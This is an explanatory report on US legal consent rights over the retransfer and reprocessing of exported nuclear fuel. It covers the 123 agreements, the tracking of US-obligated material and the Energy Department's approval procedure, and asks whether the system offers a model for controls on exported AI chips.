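# US consent rights over nuclear retransfer and reprocessing, and whether they offer a model for exported AI chips

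## Why does a buyer of American nuclear fuel need permission to reuse or resell it?

When the United States exports a reactor or nuclear fuel, the buyer's government promises not to retransfer or reprocess the material unless the United States agrees. Retransfer means sending the material to another country. Reprocessing means chemically separating the plutonium in used fuel from the uranium and waste. A supplier's right to approve or refuse what a buyer later does with an exported item is called a consent right. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress tightened in 1978, contains the American rules on retransfer and reprocessing.

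### From uranium fuel to plutonium

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to 3 to 5 per cent for power stations. A bomb needs far more, and American law counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power station is therefore no use in a weapon unless someone enriches it further.

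Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. After a few years the fuel is spent, and operators move it to a deep pool of water to cool. Plutonium makes up a small part of each heavy, dangerously radioactive fuel assembly. In 1980, for example, the Swiss utility that ran the Beznau 1 reactor asked to send 70 used assemblies to Britain. According to the Department of Energy's *Analysis of Retransfer of Special Nuclear Material* (1980), they held 21,830 kilograms of uranium and 204 kilograms of plutonium, a little under three kilograms of plutonium in each assembly.

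A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. Utilities can put the plutonium into new fuel for existing reactors, or into breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they burn. Weapon makers can use it too. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted in a legal opinion on trade with Japan that plutonium is of weapons-usable quality, unlike the low-enriched uranium in most reactors (GAO, 1988). President Ford (1976), in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, called plutonium's double use "the root of the problem".

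Experts disagreed at the time about how close a stock of plutonium brings a country to a bomb. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy* (Bell, 1977) reported that some thought a government could quickly turn such a stock into weapons in a crisis. Others scoffed at the idea of an "overnight" capability, because a bomb also takes money and technical skill that most countries lacked. Neither side doubted that plutonium was one of the essential ingredients.

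Buyers still had ordinary reasons to want to reprocess. Power companies had built their storage pools assuming that used fuel would soon leave for a reprocessing plant, and the pools were filling up. Countries with little fuel of their own saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imports.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and give up military uses of nuclear material. As Bell pointed out, they may still stockpile plutonium for peaceful purposes, and they can withdraw from the treaty. Inspectors can report missing plutonium, but they cannot stop a government from lawfully stockpiling it. A supplier with a consent right can object before anyone separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

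### Three legal instruments

American law controls nuclear exports at three moments, and a different agency takes the lead at each.

A country that wants American reactors or fuel must first have an agreement for cooperation with the United States, commonly called a 123 agreement after the section of the Act that requires it. The State Department negotiates the text with the Energy Department's technical help and concurrence. The President then submits it to Congress for two review periods totaling 90 days of session. It can then take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), reports more than 20 such agreements with single countries, plus one with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and one with the IAEA. Most run for 30 years. An agreement sets the terms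 for trade but does not oblige anyone to sell.

Each export then needs a licence or similar authorisation, which for reactors and fuel comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The State Department must first tell the commissioners that the executive branch judges the export would not harm American defence and security. The commissioners must also find that the export meets a list of conditions in the Act. Two of these conditions require the buyer to get American consent before retransferring or reprocessing the material, so the consent rights appear in the licensing rules as well as in the agreement. If the commissioners cannot make these findings, the President can still authorise the export, subject to review by Congress.

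Permission to retransfer or reprocess comes later, through a subsequent arrangement, which is a government approval, contract or similar act that carries out a 123 agreement. The Energy Department makes these decisions under Section 131 of the Act and needs the State Department's concurrence. Subsequent arrangements also include government contracts to supply nuclear material, arrangements for guarding it and plans for storing used fuel. Contracts between private companies are not subsequent arrangements and cannot replace them. The Swiss utility had signed its reprocessing contract with the British plant before 1977, knowing that it would need American approval to ship the fuel.

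### What the buyer promises

Section 123a of the Act contains nine requirements for an agreement. Three of them create the consent rights.

- Under paragraph (5), the buyer will not transfer the goods to "unauthorized persons", or send them outside its own jurisdiction or control, without American consent. This covers fuel and reactors, and also any plutonium that comes out of them.
- Under paragraph (7), the buyer will not reprocess or enrich the material without prior American approval. For plutonium, highly enriched uranium and anything that has been inside a reactor, the buyer needs approval for any other change "in form or content" as well.
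- Under paragraph (8), the buyer will store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.

These promises cover more than the material the United States ships. The plutonium in the Swiss assemblies formed in a Swiss reactor, but American conditions applied to it because the United States had enriched the uranium it came from. The conditions can also apply because of equipment. If a country buys an American reactor and runs it on uranium from somewhere else, it still needs American approval to reprocess the used fuel, because the plutonium was produced in an American reactor.

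The United States can also give consent in stages. It was to let the Swiss fuel go to Britain for reprocessing on condition that the plant kept the recovered plutonium, and any later use or transfer would need new American approval. Euratom had also agreed that its own agreement with the United States, which then covered Britain, would apply to the material, so the American conditions would still apply after the fuel left Switzerland.

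The three paragraphs make no exception for civil trade with countries that already have nuclear weapons. The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements if he finds that requiring it would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger American security. Congress must approve an exempted agreement before it takes effect, whereas other agreements take effect unless Congress votes against them. Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement now in force as non-exempt, though Congress passed a separate law in 2006 that lifted some of the Act's requirements for cooperation with India.

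Under Section 129, the United States must stop nuclear exports to any country that the President finds to have materially violated its agreement, unless he decides that stopping them would do more harm to American aims. The United States can also demand the return of its goods, and any plutonium they produced, if a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The threat of a cutoff presumably matters much less to a country that can buy its fuel and parts elsewhere.

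The buyer must ask for permission to reprocess the fuel, and the United States may grant it. Some experts want every agreement to make the buyer give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, a condition known as the "Gold Standard", but the Act does not require this.

### Requests on form MB-10

For years the United States approved nearly every request. Many agreements already required its consent before 1978, though their wording varied. In the mid-1970s the requests went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, a predecessor of the Energy Department, on a short form called MB-10. The Swiss request of 1980 used the same form. The utility filled in who was sending the fuel and who would receive it, the contract under which the uranium had come from the United States, the weights of uranium and plutonium in grams, the purpose and the planned date. The form had a line for the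 American approval below the signatures.

Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, repeats a claim from a 1979 law review article that officials granted these requests "almost as a matter of course". Bell cites a GAO report's count of about 575 approved transfers of American-supplied material between foreign countries from 1961 to 1974, and also mentions 19 transfer violations between May 1971 and July 1974.

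The agency's staff had developed five criteria internally over the years. They required an agreement with the receiving country, an acceptable end use, adequate physical security, no political difficulties and, for a private recipient, authority from its own government. The agency had not defined "acceptable", "adequate" or "political difficulties". None of the criteria required anyone to assess whether the transfer would make it easier for a country to get the bomb.

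In 1976 Switzerland, Spain and Japan each asked to send used fuel to Euratom countries for reprocessing, and the agency approved all three requests on 30 December. Bell reports that the public files contained little or no background information. The countries had reportedly claimed that their power stations would have to shut down if the fuel stayed where it was, but nothing in the public record suggested that officials had checked. The approval letters did not make clear whether they allowed reprocessing or only the shipment, although all three agreements required a further joint decision before any reprocessing could begin.

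Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted the system changed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had obtained the files and petitioned the agency in March 1977 for stricter procedures. In its statement in the House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1979), the group called the earlier reviews "cursory and informal". Bell drew on that petition, and Greenberg had testified to Congress for the same group in 1977. The figure of 575 approvals also comes without a count of refusals, so the approval rate can't be calculated from it alone.

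In the Swiss analysis, however, Energy Department officials wrote that earlier American policy had assumed reprocessing under safeguards was the appropriate way to dispose of used fuel. Officials working on that assumption had little reason to refuse a request.

### The 1978 Act

That assumption did not last. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with material from its civilian nuclear facilities, and GAO dates the strengthening of American export controls from that test. In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and urged other countries to hold off as well. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were among those that objected. Critics abroad complained that the United States, which was rich in fuel and had encouraged their nuclear programmes, was now asking countries with less fuel to make the sacrifice.

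Congress was meanwhile working on the bills that became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Jonathan Bingham, one of its main sponsors in the House, complained of the "inadequacy of present procedures" for approving retransfers. Part of the problem was that the old law let the negotiators of each agreement set the limits, because it had buyers promise not to retransfer material "except as specified in the agreement". Congress removed that exception and required American consent in every new agreement. The House committee wanted to replace the "confusing provisions" of older agreements with a plain right to approve or refuse.

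The other change, Section 131, set a legal procedure for the approvals themselves. Officials now had to consult other agencies, publish a notice and, for reprocessing, weigh the risk that a transfer would help spread nuclear weapons.

The Carter administration agreed with the aim but feared that rigid criteria would halt exports and drive buyers to other suppliers. Advocates of stricter rules replied that clear conditions would strengthen the US position in negotiations. The final Act accommodated both sides. Congress also pledged in the opening policy statement to confirm that the United States was a reliable supplier, partly by handling requests for subsequent arrangements on time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the Act's purpose as steering the growth of nuclear energy into safer forms rather than stopping it.

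It is hard for a government to keep control over the fuel it supplies and also be a reliable supplier. A power company plans its fuel decades ahead and wants to know early whether it may reuse or resell it, but a government that decides early has less control later. In the 1980s, the United States began giving some buyers consent for 30 years at a time.

Advanced AI chips also leave American possession when they are exported. The buyer can resell them, move them to another country, or rent out their computing power remotely. The United States requires its consent for later transfers and uses of nuclear fuel, and whether it could usefully do the same for chips depends partly on how well the nuclear system has worked.

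## How does the United States know which material is its own, and where it is?

A power company may buy uranium from several countries, have it enriched in another and load it all into one reactor. Uranium of the same grade looks and behaves the same whoever supplied it, so once a plant has mixed it, nobody can sort one supplier's share from another's. Governments therefore rely on accounting records to track the material their conditions apply to. Material under American conditions, including plutonium made with American fuel or in American reactors, is called US-obligated.

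### How American conditions attach

Under Article 5 of the 1995 agreement between the United States and Euratom (*Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, Official Journal of the European Communities, 1996), the supplier notifies the receiver of a planned shipment in writing, and the receiver acknowledges the notice in writing. The agreement's conditions then apply when the shipment enters the receiver's territory, even if it travels through a third country. The rules apply in both directions, so European material comes under European conditions when it enters the United States.

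Nuclear material can also cross a border without becoming subject to any conditions. According to Energy Department officials cited in GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), Kazakhstan and Russia both shipped uranium to the United States outside their agreements. American exporters have much less freedom to ship outside an agreement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license only small quantities for countries without one.

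The phrase "produced through the use of", in both the Atomic Energy Act and the agreements, brings plutonium like that in the Swiss fuel under American conditions. In the 1980s Japan bought hardly any American uranium but had most of its uranium enriched in American plants. The United States therefore had a right of approval over more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium, Milhollin (1988) told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in *Testimony*. Milhollin, a law professor, was arguing against giving up that control. He put the American share at about 90 per cent in Switzerland, 85 to 90 per cent in Sweden and 75 to 80 per cent in South Korea.

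The term "US-origin" covers far more plutonium than the United States itself exported. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Rezendes, 1996), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, reports that between 1980 and 1994 the United States exported less than three kilograms of plutonium to Japan, while Japan sent about 37,187 kilograms of US-origin plutonium to Euratom countries, which reprocessed Japan's used fuel.

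American heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, can give the United States control over the plutonium a reactor produces, just as American fuel can. Milhollin thought the United States might control the plutonium from Fugen, a Japanese experimental reactor, because Japan had obtained American heavy water for it.

### Sharing out the plutonium from mixed fuel

If only part of a reactor's fuel is US-obligated, accountants count the plutonium as US-obligated in the same proportion as the material used to produce it. This rule is in paragraph 14 of an agreed minute, a set of understandings that forms part of the Euratom agreement.

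In an illustrative case, a European utility loads 20 tonnes of fuel into a reactor, and 8 tonnes of it are US-obligated. After use, about 1 per cent of the fuel, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium. Because 40 per cent of the fuel was US-obligated, the utility records 40 per cent of the plutonium, or 80 kilograms, as US-obligated. It can reprocess or sell the other 120 kilograms without meeting US conditions, though other suppliers may have their own.

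If the reactor itself came from the United States under the agreement, the proportional rule does not apply, and all 200 kilograms are US-obligated.

In the Euratom agreement, "equipment" essentially means a complete reactor, so a European reactor with some American parts does not normally count. NRC officials told GAO that the United States had exported no power reactors to Euratom or Japan between 1980 and 1994, so for newer plants the US-obligated share usually depends on the fuel. A utility can reduce that share by buying fuel elsewhere. If the utility in the example bought only 4 tonnes of US-obligated fuel for its next load, the US-obligated plutonium from that load would fall to 40 kilograms.

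Under paragraph 15 of the minute, Euratom can meet its promises on safeguards, peaceful use and physical security "without specific tracking" of plutonium that came from American fuel in a non-American reactor. Euratom members' civil plutonium is under safeguards whatever its origin, so tracking the American part separately would add little. But for consent to reprocessing and retransfer, the government has to know how much of a batch is American.

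### Exchanging obligations

Companies can also move the conditions from one batch of material to another without moving the material. Article 9 of the Euratom agreement requires quick procedures for this, and Article 16 names the principles behind it, fungibility and equivalence. Fungibility lets a kilogram of a given material stand in for any other kilogram of the same material, and equivalence requires the substitute to match in kind and quality.

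GAO described how plants inside the United States exchange the conditions attached to uranium without moving the uranium itself. Suppose plant A holds 100 kilograms of uranium under Australian conditions and plant B holds 100 kilograms of the same type with none. If they exchange the conditions on 40 kilograms, plant A has 60 kilograms under Australian conditions and plant B has 40. Each plant files a transaction report, and the two reports should match.

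GAO counted 817 such exchanges between American facilities from October 2003 to November 2015. Commercial plants made nearly all of them, mostly because customers wanted fuel with particular obligations or none, and because shipping uranium is expensive and carries safety risks. One company told GAO that it "could not operate" without exchanges.

A few exchanges had a military purpose. The Energy Department needs uranium without foreign conditions ("unobligated" uranium) to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. In 2014 and 2015 three fuel suppliers exchanged obligations to preserve unobligated uranium for this work. The total amount of uranium under peaceful-use promises stayed the same, so the exchanges broke no promise to a foreign government. They show that a supplier country's conditions, like American consent rights in Europe, apply to a quantity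 of material rather than to particular atoms.

A single batch can also carry several sets of conditions. Uranium mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Europe and made into fuel with Japanese technology may carry obligations to all four. American accountants use combined codes for some of these combinations, such as one for Australia and Euratom. In Article 15 of the Euratom agreement, the United States and Euratom promise only to try to avoid difficulties when obligations overlap.

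### How the conditions end

American conditions on nuclear material have no fixed end date. Under Article 5, material stays under the agreement until the two sides determine that it has left Euratom's jurisdiction, that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or that it has become practically irrecoverable. For a reactor, the test is whether it is still usable for nuclear purposes. An exchange under Article 9 can also free a particular batch from the conditions, but another batch then takes them on.

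Material that leaves Euratom normally stays under American control, because a country must have its own agreement with the United States to be on the standing list of approved destinations. The promises on safeguards, peaceful use, physical security and retransfer continue even if the Euratom agreement ends. Used fuel holds recoverable plutonium for a very long time, so the accounts of it must be kept for decades.

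### The American database

The main American record is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a database that the Energy Department runs and pays for jointly with the NRC. In 2016 about 420 companies and government sites reported to it, and it processed about a million transaction records a year at a cost of roughly $4 million. Its information goes back to 1950 and includes American exports and some later transfers between foreign countries.

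The records are much better for material inside the United States than for material abroad. American plants must report their stocks and movements. Once fuel leaves the country, staff can update the record only if a foreign government reports something or asks for an approval, so they cannot use the database to find a transfer that nobody asked permission for.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) found that these limits made it harder for the government to track material internationally, and that better software would not fix them because the agreements did not require partners to report the missing data. Rezendes explained to the Senate committee in 1996 that no agreement required a country to report moving American material from one plant to another. The database also did not show whether anyone had since burned or reprocessed the fuel. At the time of GAO's review, American officials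 compared their records each year with those of Sweden, Australia and Canada, and had started a first comparison with Japan.

Euratom was the largest gap in U.S. tracking. Neither the old agreement nor the new one required its members to tell the United States when they moved American material among themselves. The State Department was negotiating for a yearly report, but Euratom would give only the total for all its members, not figures for each country or facility. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) concluded that the new agreement would not correct the tracking problem.

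Even the export figures differed when GAO compared the records of the Energy Department, the NRC and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department had recorded plutonium sales to Denmark, Greece and Portugal, none of which had a nuclear power programme. The NRC had no record of licences for Greece or Portugal, and only one for Denmark, for five grams. NRC officials doubted that the sales had taken place, but could not rule them out because material moved freely within Euratom.

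The Energy Department was replacing the database's software at the time. GAO advised it to stop because nobody had planned or tested the new system properly, but the department switched over in September 1995. In December a technical committee at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was overseeing the work, warned that the new system was likely to fail. By 2016 the domestic records, at least, were mostly accurate. GAO tested the data on the 817 exchanges and found few errors.

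### The missing inventory

In 1992 Congress ordered the NRC to report the location of all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported, and what had become of it. International guidelines call for the strictest protection for fresh, highly enriched uranium containing as little as 5 kilograms of uranium-235.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the NRC had 90 days and verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still overseas in January 1993, a little under 7 per cent. Its estimates matched the foreign partners' figures in 22 cases and differed in 6. In 8 more, the partners did not answer in time. The NRC wrote in its report that a full check could take several more months, if Euratom agreed to take part. The agencies told GAO that they had never updated the report.

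The Energy Department believed that more than 10,000 of the 16,000 kilograms were in fuel from special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and that about 2,000 more were mostly in Euratom countries. It considered all of this material adequately protected or still in use. Officials thus had a fair idea which countries held most of the uranium, but they had not confirmed the amounts.

GAO asked several offices for a current list of American material abroad by country, site and quantity, but none could supply one. The staff who ran NMMSS said it was an accurate record of exports but nobody should use it to estimate current stocks. They suggested that the office that brought uranium back to the United States had good data on locations. That office replied that keeping such an inventory was not its job. A long-serving Energy Department contractor had tried to build a list from several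 sources but could not reconcile them.

By 2011 the United States compared records every year with five partners, up from three in the mid-1990s, but exchanged facility-level figures with only one. The yearly report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the report for all 27 Euratom members was one page. In 1995 the government estimated that plants in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium over the following 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States would not know which European countries or facilities held it.

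IAEA inspectors could not supply the missing information. They check how much material a country has but do not record which supplier's conditions apply to it, and the agency keeps its figures confidential. The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC nevertheless saw IAEA safeguards as an important way to account for American material. All three rejected GAO's proposal for yearly comparisons with every partner, calling it impractical and unnecessary.

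They had a practical reason. The agreements are reciprocal, so a partner that supplied facility-level figures could ask for the same in return. The United States would have had to report on hundreds of sites that held Australian uranium, in exchange for Australian reports on a few sites that held American material. Australia compared records with every partner each year and reported the results to its parliament. It had far less foreign material to account for, which presumably made the arrangement easier.

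GAO's main objection was that, without an inventory, nobody could tell whether partners were asking for permission every time they should. The missing inventory matters more for storage and small transfers than for large commercial reprocessing plants, whose work is hard to hide. Officials told GAO they had no list of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium stores that need American approval, apart from those named in one agreement.

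### Visits to foreign sites

None of the United States' agreements gave it a specific right to check whether a partner was guarding American material properly, so officials could visit only when the host allowed it. Visits were easier to arrange when the country wanted something, such as a licence for more uranium.

American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. They judged that security met the IAEA's guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. For the other 7, the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. Officials gave priority to countries with the most dangerous material, so the results do not show how secure American material was in general.

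US officials aimed to visit every country with large amounts of weapons-usable American material at least once every five years. GAO estimated that they had missed this target in 21 countries since 1987 and met it in 2. After visits that found poor security, US teams took five years or more to return in 13 of 21 cases. GAO also identified 12 facilities that had received large amounts of highly enriched uranium and that US teams had never visited.

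Some visits led to improvements. At one site GAO visited, the government had posted an armed guard and was building a 12-foot fence after American advice. The Energy Department argued that the absence of thefts was the best measure of success. It knew of no thefts from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when thieves took two rods of low-enriched fuel. GAO replied that reported thefts are a poor measure when the owner does not have a full inventory.

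### What has improved

The clearest progress has come from taking material back, which leaves less to track. By 2011 the Energy Department had removed more than 1,240 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium from foreign sites, clearing it entirely from 14 countries and Taiwan.

Congress also ordered a new count, limited to fuel and targets for research and test reactors. *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (Horn and Emche, 2015) describes how NRC staff went through nearly 1,700 export transactions and 1,400 imports. The United States had exported about 22,600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to 35 countries since 1957, and about 6,100 kilograms remained in 20 countries at the end of 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors* (2014). The new count was much more complete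 than the 1993 count, but NRC staff still could not definitively reconcile the records, according to the news site Breaking Energy.

ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015), reporting on another GAO audit, says American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites in more than 20 years. The sites held over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department blamed political difficulties, including access to key sites, and technical concerns.

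Accounting inside the United States has improved more. The NRC proposed in the Federal Register (2003) that American companies track foreign-obligated material and anything they produced with it, and NMMSS began recording obligations in October of that year. The system now runs hundreds of automatic checks on each transaction. But GAO found in 2016 that one plant had promised more foreign-obligated uranium than it held, and that the shortfall had lasted 18 months, through three rounds of checks. Energy Department officials said no such shortfall had outlasted a yearly check since 2010.

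These improvements mainly help the United States keep its promises to other suppliers. But the yearly reports it owes Australia, Canada and Euratom give national totals without breaking them down by facility, much like the one-page report on American material in Europe.

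## How does the Energy Department approve a retransfer or reprocessing request?

A request for permission is one of the few occasions when the United States gets exact figures for its nuclear material abroad. When the Energy Department approves a transfer of natural uranium under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, the approval can take effect 15 days after the department publishes a notice. To approve reprocessing, the department must also report to two committees of Congress and consider whether the approval would add significantly to the risk of proliferation.

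### Seven kinds of arrangement

The text of Section 131, in the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, lists seven kinds of subsequent arrangement:

- contracts to supply nuclear material and equipment
- approvals for a buyer to transfer material, facilities or technology, where the 123 agreement requires prior approval
- authorisations to distribute nuclear material and equipment that do not go through the usual export licensing procedures
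- arrangements for physical security
- arrangements for storing or disposing of used fuel
- arrangements for applying safeguards
- any other arrangement that the President finds important for preventing proliferation.

A request to retransfer fuel falls under the second item. Reprocessing does not appear in the list by name, but a later subsection sets extra rules for approving it. Congress added that it did not intend to prohibit the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel "permanently or unconditionally".

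### From request to approval

The request is made on the MB-10 form. Authorities on both the sending and receiving sides sign it, and the sender promises to report the actual date and quantity within 30 days of the planned transfer.

The Energy Department needs the State Department's concurrence, but it only has to consult the Defense Department and the NRC. If the request requires policy negotiations with a foreign government over a retransfer or the storage of used fuel, the State Department leads them.

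Congress told the agencies in 1978 to agree on "orderly and expeditious procedures" with fixed deadlines and a named official responsible for meeting each one. McManus and Marshall (1980), who had both worked on nuclear exports at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the resulting procedures in *United States Nuclear Export Controls*. That agency and the Commerce Department took part in the reviews at the time. The agencies had 15 days to give preliminary views and ask for more information. The Energy Department had another 15 days to propose an answer, and the others then had 20 days to comment in writing. Disagreements went to an interagency group on nuclear exports, which settled most of them, and the rest could go as high as the President.

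If the Secretary of State, Energy or Defense, or the NRC, thinks an arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department must write a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. This is an unclassified study of whether the safeguards and the buyer's promises are enough to keep the material in peaceful use. The State Department has 60 days to write it, and the Energy Department may not approve the request in the meantime unless the President waives the requirement and explains why to Congress. After 60 days, the Energy Department can go ahead with its notice even if the statement is late.

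This rule was weaker under the 1978 text. Only the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could decide that a request needed a statement, and he was free not to write one. Congress changed this in 1998, when it abolished the agency and gave its work on these requests to the State Department.

Kerr and Nikitin explain that Section 133 of the Act requires one more consultation for large transfers of weapons-usable material, meaning more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or more than 5 kilograms of uranium enriched above 20 per cent. The Energy Department must ask the Defense Department whether security during the transfer will be adequate to deter theft, sabotage and terrorism. If the Defense Department sees a genuine terrorist threat, it must assess the risk in writing and describe the extra protection it considers necessary.

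Finally, the Energy Department makes a written finding that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". It publishes the finding and a notice of the arrangement in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The approval can take effect 15 days later.

The Act gives these decisions to the Secretary of Energy, who has delegated them to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA looks after American nuclear weapons and runs the department's non-proliferation programmes. Its staff handle the requests, and its officials sign the notices.

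### Routine transfers

The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2016) describes a plan by the Canadian company Cameco to send 400 tonnes of natural uranium from Ontario to Urenco, which would enrich it for a fee at its plant in Gronau, Germany. Cameco had obtained the uranium from an American mill under an export licence, so moving it to Germany required American consent. An NNSA deputy administrator signed the notice on 11 March. The notice was published on 4 April, and the approval could take effect from 19 April.

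The notice is only a few paragraphs long. It lists the companies, the weights, the purpose and the original licence number, then states without giving reasons that the transfer would not be inimical to American security. This is probably enough for natural uranium moving from one close ally to another, but an outsider could not use the notice to check the department's judgement.

The same procedure applies to very different quantities. One notice covered 5,250 tonnes of natural uranium that Cameco wanted to send to Urenco in the Netherlands, over 13 times the amount in the 2016 case (Federal Register, 2020). Another notice, published the same day, covered 147 grams of highly enriched uranium that companies in Japan were sending to Britain for treatment and disposal (Federal Register, 2020). Two years later, a notice covered two transfers of 640 tonnes each from Canada to the Urenco plants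 in the Netherlands and Germany (Federal Register, 2022).

Used fuel can also go through the ordinary procedure if nobody plans to reprocess it. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2006) concerned five used fuel rods that a Swedish laboratory wanted to send to Norway for examination. The rods contained 85 grams of plutonium, and the Norwegian institute was to return them afterwards. An office director in the department signed the notice.

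### Extra steps for reprocessing and plutonium

Section 131b sets further requirements for approving three activities: sending used fuel to a third country for reprocessing, reprocessing it, and later transferring more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium. The 500-gram threshold applies only to the separated plutonium, so a shipment of used fuel for reprocessing must meet the further requirements however little plutonium it contains.

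The Energy Department must send a report explaining its reasons to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It must then wait for 15 days of "continuous session". Weekends count, but long recesses do not, and the count starts again if Congress adjourns at the end of its final session. A wait that begins just before a recess can therefore last much longer than 15 days. In an emergency, the wait is only 15 calendar days. The President has delegated the power to declare an emergency to the Secretary of Energy, who also decides on the request.

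The Energy and State Departments must also judge the risk of proliferation, giving most weight to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion. The test is stricter for newer plants. If a plant had neither reprocessed power-reactor fuel nor received American approval to do so before 10 March 1978, both Secretaries must find that the approval will not significantly increase the risk. For older plants, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. The same difference applies to transfers of the separated plutonium to countries without nuclear weapons.

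Congress does not vote on subsequent arrangements. Section 131b requires only a report to Congress and a waiting period, although Kerr and Nikitin describe these arrangements as covering cooperation that needs "additional congressional approval". During the waiting period, members can question officials or write to the President. To stop an approval that the President supports, Congress would ordinarily have to pass a new law.

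Congress gave itself the power to block one kind of subsequent arrangement, a commitment to store used fuel from foreign power reactors in the United States. Under Section 131f, the government must submit the commitment, or a general plan for such storage, to Congress for 60 days of session. The two houses can block it with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. Kerr and Nikitin warn, discussing a similar rule for export licences, that a 1983 Supreme Court decision may have made such resolutions unconstitutional. Still, the drafters of the 1978 law gave Congress a stronger say over bringing foreign fuel to the United States than over separating plutonium from it abroad.

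Two recent notices concern fuel from OPAL, a research reactor near Sydney. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2018) describes Australia's plan to send 236 used fuel assemblies to the La Hague reprocessing plant in France. They contained about 508 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 4.4 kilograms of plutonium. Orano, the French company that runs the plant, would own the recovered plutonium and put it into new fuel for civilian reactors. Any plutonium left in the waste would go back to Australia, sealed in glass.

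The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) covered another 186 OPAL assemblies, containing about 425 kilograms of uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium. Orano would again own the recovered plutonium, for use in power stations in France or elsewhere in the European Union. The acting head of the NNSA signed the notice on 30 April, and it appeared on 8 May. The approval could take effect no earlier than 23 May, and only after the 15 days of session had also passed.

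In both cases, the head of the NNSA made two findings, one on American security and one on proliferation risk. The notices describe the material and its use in some detail but do not explain how the department weighed the risk. The department gives its reasoning in the report to the two committees.

### The first cases

On 17 August 1978, months after the new Act passed, the Energy Department told Congress that it intended to let the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) send 126 used fuel assemblies to Windscale in England for reprocessing. This was the first subsequent arrangement for reprocessing to come before Congress under the Act, and Kerr and Nikitin record it as the first one approved. Approval was still pending when officials testified to the House Committee on International Relations on 3 October.

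Jonathan Bingham, the subcommittee chairman, was largely responsible for the delay. The department had treated Windscale as an existing plant, to which the looser test applied, although Britain had not yet built the plant that was to process this fuel. Bingham wrote to President Carter on 15 September, six days before the waiting period ended, and Senator John Glenn also objected. In response, and without any vote in Congress, the department held back its final decision and redid its analysis under the stricter test. It sent the new analysis on 28 September, with the same conclusion as before.

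The administration also had a rule that was not in the Act. Joseph Nye, the State Department official in charge of the policy, had announced in May 1977 that the United States would consider requests case by case and approve them where there was a clear need, meaning that a power company was running out of room for used fuel and might have to shut down its reactor. The buyer also had to be trying to expand its storage, and the United States kept a veto over what happened to the plutonium. The administration had approved three requests on these terms since April 1977.

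TEPCO based its case for physical need on a shortage of space in its storage pool. The pool had 820 spaces, of which used fuel filled 151 and another 118 were unusable. The company said Japanese rules required it to keep 548 spaces free, enough to unload the whole reactor. That left three spaces for more used fuel. TEPCO planned to remove 96 more assemblies at the next refuelling, so it would be 93 spaces short.

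Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council disputed this. The Japanese rule, as TEPCO had quoted it, required enough storage for normal operation and did not mention a reserve for a whole reactor's worth of fuel. Even if the company read the rule correctly, he argued, it would not need the reserve until it restarted the reactor around June 1979. TEPCO had eight months to install racks that held the assemblies closer together, a job that took American utilities about two weeks, but it was putting this off until after the restart.

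John Deutch replied for the Energy Department that Japanese regulations did not allow TEPCO to use its reserve. He also thought analysts in Washington could not replace the judgement of the engineers who ran the plant. Bingham asked how the department could stop companies from building up a case for need. Deutch said the department would be very reluctant to approve a request if it saw a company doing this, but he did not think TEPCO had.

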